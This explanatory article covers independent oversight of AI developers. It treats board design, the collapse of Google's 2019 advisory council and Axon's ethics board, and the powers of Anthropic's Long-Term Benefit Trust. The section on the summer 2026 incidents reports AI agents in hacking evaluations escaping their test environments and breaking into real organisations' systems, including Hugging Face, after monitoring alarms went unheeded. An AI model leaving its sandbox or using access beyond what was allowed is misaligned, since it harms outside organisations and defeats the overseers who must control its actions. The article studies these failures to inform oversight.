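# Independent oversight boards and civil-society bodies that scrutinise AI developers

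## Who scrutinises AI developers, and why from outside?

Independent oversight of AI developers means that people who do not answer to a company's managers check how it builds, tests and releases its AI systems. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The overseers range from a trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's directors to campaign groups that work from published documents. Many of them can learn only what the companies allow them to.

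Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model shows them. The European Union and California now require some disclosure by law. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard outside audit exists.

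### Why a developer's word is not enough

The developer holds the evidence about its models because its staff run the tests, keep the training records and see how a model behaves inside the company before anyone else can use it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a reader of the published results usually cannot tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in the company's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades AI companies' documentation every week, takes that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) as an admission that a report can run to hundreds of pages and still be incomplete.

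Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details ought to stay secret. A full description of a safeguard helps people break it, and a full account of how a model might assist a biological attack is itself dangerous. This is the case for letting an outsider read the confidential material and publish a conclusion about it.

The developer also gains from release. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest" because the managers who judge whether a model is safe enough are also competing on speed and market share, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the point to Amodei's own company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market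 while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because someone who believes in caution can still be badly placed to judge how cautious to be.

Some of the risk from AI falls on people other than its developers. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said that developers' profits are private while the harms are socialised. The contributor had in mind an extreme case, in which an AI could automate the economy and possibly cause human extinction, and the developer would never pay for the casualties. One anonymous comment is weak evidence about AI companies in particular, but the mechanism is common. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes will spend too little on preventing it, as economists know from pollution.

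Developers know their own systems better than outsiders do, and they risk losing customers and facing lawsuits if their models cause harm. These are fair arguments for relying on developers' own checks, but Brundage and colleagues argue that customers cannot see how safe a model is, so a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. They add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. Government testers in the United States and Britain have found safety problems that insiders missed in models before release, and the developers fixed them. Those developers had agreed to the tests, so these cases provide little evidence of what happens when a company doesn't want to know about problems.

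### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a test of hacking skill at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* estimates that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by then.

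OpenAI gave more details in a technical report in late August. As Sabin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and OpenAI's own on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

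OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

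These events count partly in the developers' favour. Anthropic investigated voluntarily and published what it found, and OpenAI published the embarrassing detail about June. But Anthropic began its search only after a competitor's disclosure, about three months after the first break-in. The victims had not detected it and might never have learned of it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Hugging Face caught its intruder because it had good security staff and tools, but the public is poorly protected if it has to rely on companies having them.

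### The kinds of overseer

The table sorts the overseers by where they stand in relation to the company. Government testers are there for contrast.

| Kind of overseer | Examples | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts and board committees inside the company's structure | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Appoint directors, or review safety decisions |
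| Outside boards | Meta's Oversight Board | Rule or advise on company decisions under a charter |
| Evaluators and auditors | METR; Redwood Research | Test models, or check a company's safety claims |
| Campaign groups and ratings | Center for Democracy and Technology | Compare published conduct with promises, and press for change |
| Government testers | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the UK AI Security Institute | Test models, often before release |

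An evaluator is an organisation that tests models or examines a developer's safety claims. An audit is a narrower check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can write working attack code, while an auditor would ask whether the company had promised to test for that, whether it did, and whether it then took the precautions it had promised. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to cover the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

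Discussions of oversight often mention public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that the law requires to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the duty as a balance between shareholders, the people the company's activities affect, and its stated mission. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of earnings, but it does not tell them when to do so. It is also not an overseer, and it gives outsiders no access to the company's files.

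Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving inspection entirely to governments. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow a technology that changes this fast, and they would rather not give one institution all the power of inspection. They also don't trust private auditors to do the job alone, so they propose that private bodies carry out inspections while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligent work.

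### Five tests and four steps of power

Two bodies with similar names can differ a great deal in what they are able to do. Five questions bring out the difference:

- **Who chooses the overseer?** If the chief executive picks the members, the chief executive can also decline to renew the awkward ones.
- **Who pays it?** Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.
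- **What may it see?** Most evaluators get the same access to a model as an ordinary customer, with no view of internal records.
- **What may it publish?** Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results.
- **What can it stop?** For most of the bodies in the table, the honest answer is nothing.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a good test case for these questions. OpenAI arranged for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine its models' behaviour. Redwood Research reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment from it. METR has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, which came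 after the June alarm. Their scope left out earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They published their findings. The inquiry was therefore strong on payment and publication but weaker on choice and access, and it had no power to stop anything.

From weakest to strongest, an overseer may have the power to see what a company is doing, publish what it has seen, require an answer, and block a decision. A company required to answer must respond, perhaps with written reasons or documents, but may then do as it likes. If the overseer can block a decision, its rulings are binding, meaning that the company must carry them out. Without that power, its conclusions are advisory, and the company may decline to follow them. Advice still has some force when the overseer can publish it, because the company then has to refuse in public.

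An oversight body can have a strong power but lack a more basic one that it needs. A committee with the right to halt a release, for example, can use that right only if somebody tells it about the problem. Testers often have the reverse difficulty, because they can find a problem but can't make the company fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include agreed ways of measuring, a channel for reporting a failed check, and a rule that the company must fix what the tester finds. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* covers Anthropic's own call for part of this, in the form of binding audits of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),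 Amodei makes the control of a model depend partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and nearly every dispute about oversight bodies is about that requirement.

### A failed test, one week before launch

Corvane, an invented developer, is a week from launching a model when its safety staff find that the model gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen in 6 of 50 attempts. Corvane has committed in its published framework not to release such a model without further safeguards, which would take a month to build. The product team calls the test unrealistic, and a competitor is launching in the same week as Corvane. The chief executive makes the final decision. Stokel-Walker reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where an internal group gives advice and the chief executive or a stand-in decides.

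A board committee with authority to halt releases could stop this one on Tuesday, but only if it knows about the test result. A rule requiring staff to report failed tests is therefore as important as the authority itself. The committee's members must also be willing to act. If they also sit on the commercial company's board, they will be weighing the risk from the pathogen against a quarter's lost revenue. A trust that appoints directors works more slowly. It can replace a board that ignores such warnings, and the directors know this, but it is unlikely to find and seat new directors by the weekend.

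An outside board's powers depend on its charter. If it hears only complaints about products already on sale, it cannot take up a case until the product launches on Monday. If it may question Corvane at any time, it can demand written reasons for going ahead, but if Corvane has, say, sixty days to reply, the reasons will arrive long after the launch.

An evaluator under contract may have found the same fault independently. It can tell Corvane, and it can tell the public if the contract allows. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, outsiders with access like that of employees, would be better placed because they might see the result the day it came in and would be tasked with reporting incidents, but they still could not stop the release. An auditor would compare the launch with the framework and record a clear breach. That would block the release only if a law, an insurer or a large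 customer had made a clean audit a condition. A favourable audit from last spring would be no guide, because Corvane has changed the model since.

Campaign groups would know nothing this week unless an employee leaked the result. After the launch, they could search Corvane's safety report for the missing test, lower its rating, or complain to a state attorney general, who can compel an answer. Alabama's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack. A government tester might have had the model for weeks and found the fault first. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester could only advise Corvane to wait, but a licensing law could let it forbid the launch.

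Now suppose Corvane's staff dismiss the result as the product of a faulty test and rerun the test with easier settings, and the model passes. The committee receives a clean report and has no reason to halt anything. The auditor will find the first run only if it is allowed to read the raw records as well as the summary. The embedded evaluator perhaps has the best chance of finding it, if the staff discussed the rerun somewhere the evaluator could see.

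## How should an oversight board be set up, and why did earlier ones fail?

An oversight board's charter sets the limits of what the board can do. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and its resources. The paper defines an ethics board as any group meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, which includes committees of employees as well as panels of outsiders. It gives reasons for and against each option but does not recommend one design for every company.

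### The design choices

A board could take on any of six jobs. It could review model releases and research publications while the company can still fix or withhold something dangerous, though only if its members have the expertise and authority. It could advise the company's directors on larger matters, such as research priorities, new investors or military contracts, but it can rarely compel them, so its influence depends on whether they care about risk. It could help with risk assessments, but the company's own teams may then check less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. It could review the company's risk management as a whole, which is most useful where no internal audit exists but takes more time and specialist knowledge than part-time members usually have. It could interpret the company's ethics principles, which could influence many decisions unless the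 principles are only publicity. Finally, it could be a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager wants to release a flawed model could then report the problem without leaking sensitive information, but staff must trust the board first, and a badly handled case could make things worse.

The board's legal form determines how easily the company can ignore or abolish it. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and what the company is like, but management can disband the board, and members who object may damage their careers. An external board is a separate legal entity that can bind the company by contract, and its members are freer to put the public first. It could also serve several developers and build up expertise. But outsiders take longer to learn what is going on, and Schuett and colleagues expect the board's independence to deter most companies from accepting it.

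If the required majority or quorum is too high, the board may be unable to act. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. Companies and boards must also agree whether decisions are binding. A contract can make them binding, and it might set penalties or let the directors overrule the board by an equally large majority. Even then, a determined company can break the contract and accept the consequences. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards would reduce risk more than non-binding ones, but companies would resist them and the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

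A board also needs money and information. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer that it fund the board indirectly, such as by paying several years' funding into a trust. Information from the company may be slanted, late or buried in a long document. Members can check it against what internal auditors and trusted employees tell them, though whistleblowers may err in the other direction. Members can also hire outside experts, although a company that welcomes outside scrutiny would probably have hired them already.

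### Google's council, 2019

On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019) announced an eight-member panel to advise Google in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its members were a behavioural economist, a mathematician, two AI researchers, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a company working on unmanned systems, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The panel was to meet four times, starting in April, to discuss hard questions arising under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness.

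On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over what they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views (Fortune, 2019). Thousands signed it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Dyan Gibbens, the head of the unmanned-systems company, was also contentious, according to MIT Technology Review, because thousands of employees had already protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

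Schuett and colleagues blame the failure of Google's council on the choice of its first members, and suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often choose them. That would probably have helped, but the appointments mattered more than they should have because the council's mandate was weak. It had no decisions to make and offered the public little except its members' names, so Google's staff judged it by those. Its legal form didn't protect it either, since Google could end it by adding an editor's note to the top of the original announcement.

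In that note, Google promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. It has not created a clear replacement with power over its AI work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of 12 developers' published commitments, gives Google DeepMind 10% for oversight by a body beyond the board of directors. Google DeepMind's framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without clarifying whether they oversee or only advise. The score is based on what the company has written down, so actual practice could be better.

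### Axon's board, 2018 to 2022

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to American police, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes eleven members, including technologists, lawyers and people with experience in law enforcement. Their mandate was to advise, and expressly not to approve products. In return, Axon agreed to operating principles that included involving the board at the earliest stages of a new product.

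For four years the arrangement worked fairly well. The board concluded in 2019 that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop it. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, the company disconnected a feature from another product after board members raised concerns about protecting people who submit evidence of police misconduct.

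In spring 2022 the twelve-member board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial and listed the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to install armed drones in schools and other public places, linked to AI surveillance. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, says in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he begged Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith defended himself by saying that the drone might save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea.

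Nine members resigned on 6 June, including Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time the company had not asked for it.

Axon's failure was therefore one of decision procedure. The duty to consult was a promise with no penalty attached. A contract could have obliged Axon to bring the plan to the board and wait, say, thirty days for an answer. That is much less than a veto, and a company might accept it more readily. Walker's announcement and the Axon board's first report give these answers to the five tests:

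| Test | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Google | Axon chose the first members; the board ratified later ones |
| Who paid it? | No fee announced | Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings |
| What could it see? | Questions arising under Google's AI principles | Products in development, with detailed answers from engineers |
| What could it publish? | Google planned a summary of the discussions | Its own reports, but nothing confidential about unreleased products without Axon's consent |
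| What could it stop? | Nothing | Nothing |

Axon halted the drone project as the members left. In September 2022 it created a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found that an Axon executive led the council and that the council's operating principles were not on Axon's website. By then Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, though it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale. In its *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025), Axon promises that its robots will never decide on their own to use force, a rule the former board members had recommended in January 2023. Drones are now a large business for the company. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion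 deal covering the United States and Canada.

The board's advice against face recognition on body cameras, its clearest success, held for six years. That was a reasonable result for a board that met twice a year, but Axon was free to drop the advice. In December 2025 the company began testing the technology in Edmonton, Canada, against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was research, not a product launch. Friedman objected, in an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon should disclose the evaluations behind the accuracy claim. A researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme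 she had observed in Canada.

### Who should sit, and for how long

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also want members of varied backgrounds, including people from historically marginalised groups, because a varied board is more likely to notice an unfamiliar risk. Most of the boards they list have between 10 and 20 seats, so each specialist appointed leaves fewer seats for other members. A board could instead invite specialists to particular meetings, with or without a vote, and keep the permanent seats for people with broader judgement.

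Breadth also depends on who is willing to join. Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. An open letter to the new board (hosted by EFF, 2018) urged it to declare at the outset that some products are always unethical to deploy. The members who did join admitted in their first report that the board was less diverse than it should be. Google's council was meant to offer diverse perspectives, which gave it some reason to include a prominent conservative, but many employees thought James's views disqualified her from advising on fairness. Schuett and colleagues warn that a highly controversial member can put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility.

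Technical experts often have ties to the industry, because most work on frontier models happens there. Excluding them all would leave a board unable to question a developer's engineers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) discuss the rule at FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerages, that public governors must outnumber industry representatives. They report a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the public majority weakens without anyone changing the rule. A board would therefore have to check its members' interests on appointment and throughout their terms. Nguyen and colleagues also want reserved seats for public-interest organisations, and rules to stop evaluators from treating the work as a step towards a job at a developer.

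Long terms make members less dependent on whoever reappoints them, but keep the same people in place while the technology changes. Meta's Oversight Board uses three-year terms, renewable twice. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a member's decisions. But such rules protect members only if the company cannot close the board. Google did not need to remove James, because it could abolish the whole council.

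If the company fills vacancies, it can gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer that the board choose its own new members after the first round. Members of Axon's board chose new members in roughly this way, and some of them worried that the board would perpetuate itself. Letting outsiders nominate candidates while the board makes the choice would reduce both risks.

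### Respectability and resignation

Critics argue that an advisory board mainly makes a company look respectable, which is known as ethics washing. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that it was a mistake to rely on companies to set up boards for the harms of their own products. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, said that ethics gives way to commercial pressure because it is not legally binding, so the law has to be a backstop. Smith's post about Edmonton supports the critics. He wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether it had approved of the trial.

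Members who lend a company their good name can also publicly withdraw it by resigning. Schuett and colleagues list resignation, or the threat of it, among the ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to obey its board. At Axon, the resignations halted the drone project, at least for a time. The former members later published a critical report, and a foundation that held shares asked other shareholders to vote against the drones, citing the failure to consult.

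But members can resign only once, and they lose their access when they do. Axon had a more limited council in place about three months after members of its board resigned. Threatening to resign is more useful than resigning, and the threat works best when the company has published its duties to the board, as Axon had, so that outsiders can recognise a breach.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals try to connect oversight boards more closely to decision-makers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) starts with the company's own directors, because only they oversee senior management, and points to the risk and audit committees common in other industries. Schuett and colleagues had already suggested that an ethics board should report to such a committee. Few developers have such a committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found risk oversight by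 the board of directors at only three of 12 companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver and, in a much weaker form, Anthropic. In most of the 12 companies, the chief executive keeps wide discretion over releases.

*SCOR* (2025) recommends pairing an outside advisory board with an internal committee, as the software company SAP does, to combine outsiders' independence with insiders' information. In its illustrative example, the overseers can veto a product, but there is no evidence yet that a company would let them veto a valuable one.

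*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board that would approve an AI system before the company's own staff could use it, and would set out who may use it and for what. A board that reviews only public releases would have had no reason to look at the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Independent experts could staff this board, but the company might still appoint them.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers sign a single agreement committing both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that a company that loses interest cannot quietly withdraw either. The proposal is for a national standards body, but the same clause would suit a company's own board. Under such an agreement, Axon could not have kept paying its advisers while shutting them out of its plans.

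## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. This power makes it harder to close or ignore than Google's advisory council, which Google closed with an editor's note, or Axon's ethics board, which Axon did not ask before announcing its armed drones. The trust has up to five members, who own no part of Anthropic. It does not manage the company and cannot itself order Anthropic to hold back a model.

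Anthropic created the trust to protect its purpose as a public benefit corporation, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Even in a public benefit corporation, directors are usually elected by shareholders, who may care mostly about profit. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The number of seats the trust could fill was to rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust has had the right to fill four seats since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

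### The trustees

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds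 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. A trustee therefore gains nothing when a new model lifts the share price. The trust is weaker on expertise, since Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees would probably need help from staff or outside experts to judge whether a test result suggesting danger was sound.

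### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, sets out:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
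| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other shareholder matters. The founders hold 50.1% of this vote, so they win whenever they vote together, even though their stakes in the company are small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. They lose the 50.1% once the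 holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' majority gives them no vote on the trust's four board seats. But Zinner reports that filling one of those four requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

### Replacing the chief executive

The board supervises Anthropic's management, so the directors would decide whether to dismiss Amodei. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they could urge their four directors to vote him out and replace any who refused. Four votes out of seven would be enough. The founders' 50.1% would not save his job, but it would let him stay on the board, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects.

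On paper, then, the trust has a majority on the board, provided that it has filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. Because the trust had not filled the vacancy, it went without its majority for more than four months, with three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most questions he could have decided a three–three vote against the trust's directors. He would have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would still have failed to remove him.

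A dismissal could also be reversed. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days. Anthropic's founders might command similar loyalty, and they would still control three board seats during the dispute.

### Changing the trust's powers

In this case, the outcome probably depends on Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock seems designed for such cases. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a planned class of employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

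Anthropic had long acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, quotes the company's description of these "failsafe" provisions. Anthropic did not specify a percentage in that description. The earlier charter did set voting thresholds for changes affecting the trust, but Anthropic has since replaced it.

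The charter of September 2026, the last before the listing, contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, loops found. It allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. The charter protected the trust well, but the agreement could have undone that protection.

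Employees are an odd choice to protect the trust's powers. Those who own shares would lose money if delaying a model hurt the business, and all of them work for managers whom the founders lead. They might also be the first to notice if the founders were being reckless. But if the trust dismissed a popular chief executive, employees who had wanted him to stay would decide whether to reduce its powers.

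Large investors have less influence. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but all of it is Class N, which generally carries no vote. If the trust's Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. They would still have to weigh safety against profit, but the new holder could choose directors who gave safety little weight.

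### Delaying a risky model

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, management would normally prevail. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can give advice, which Anthropic describes as part of their job, but the company does not have to follow it.

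To do more, the trustees would have to persuade the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust elected both of the members KSL names: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If a majority of the board ordered a delay, management would have to obey. But the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release.

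The trustees would also need to know about the danger in time. The charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Such notice would help if Anthropic were about to hand a powerful model to another company, but not necessarily with an ordinary product launch, where the trustees might depend on a director or an employee to alert them.

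### A quiet record

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. Its visible work consists mostly of appointments, such as Narasimhan's to the board in April 2026. It also contributed a closing commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its purpose. If trustees had privately talked Amodei out of a bad decision, the public record would not show it. METR, which has no vote at Anthropic, has publicly criticised the company's risk report in detail.

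The trust's secrecy makes its record harder to judge. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, complain of "near-total opacity" and point to the unpublished trust agreement, the one-year terms and the shareholders' poorly understood power to override the trust. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have some interest in recommending its model, but others made the same complaint. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. loops also wants Anthropic to publish a voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust's four seats could give it much less power than they appear to.

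The one-year terms are a smaller problem because the trustees, rather than Anthropic, decide on renewals. But when only four seats are filled, three trustees could drop a dissenter at the end of the year. Yoshino and Lemos would prefer fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

The founders' influence is harder to assess. They helped choose the first trustees, who could then choose like-minded successors. Frazier thinks this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic replies that the trustees have no financial stake and do not answer to management. It separately defends the founders' voting power, saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but Anthropic also presents the trust as a check on how it develops AI, which would be most useful when the founders are wrong.

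Critics also see merit in the design. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative", and Amodei agrees with them that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangements "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", though he adds that relying on five people is a gamble on their character. In an ordinary listed company, directors who delayed a profitable product might lose their seats at the next shareholder vote, but shareholders cannot vote out four of Anthropic's directors. The trust is therefore better at protecting cautious directors than at stopping reckless managers.

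### What the listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats, but control of the other three changed. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors holding preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' new share carries a majority of the vote for all three seats, so outside investors have lost the seat they controlled.

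Because the trust chooses most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements, including having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on that committee, which also receives notice of new trustees. Anthropic has not disclosed any power for her to veto them.

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees who own stock. Anthropic also has contractual commitments, which Zinner puts at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. A long delay to an important model would reduce the revenue available to pay them. In the short run, however, the listing left Anthropic better able to afford caution, because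 it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than enough to cover that first year of commitments.

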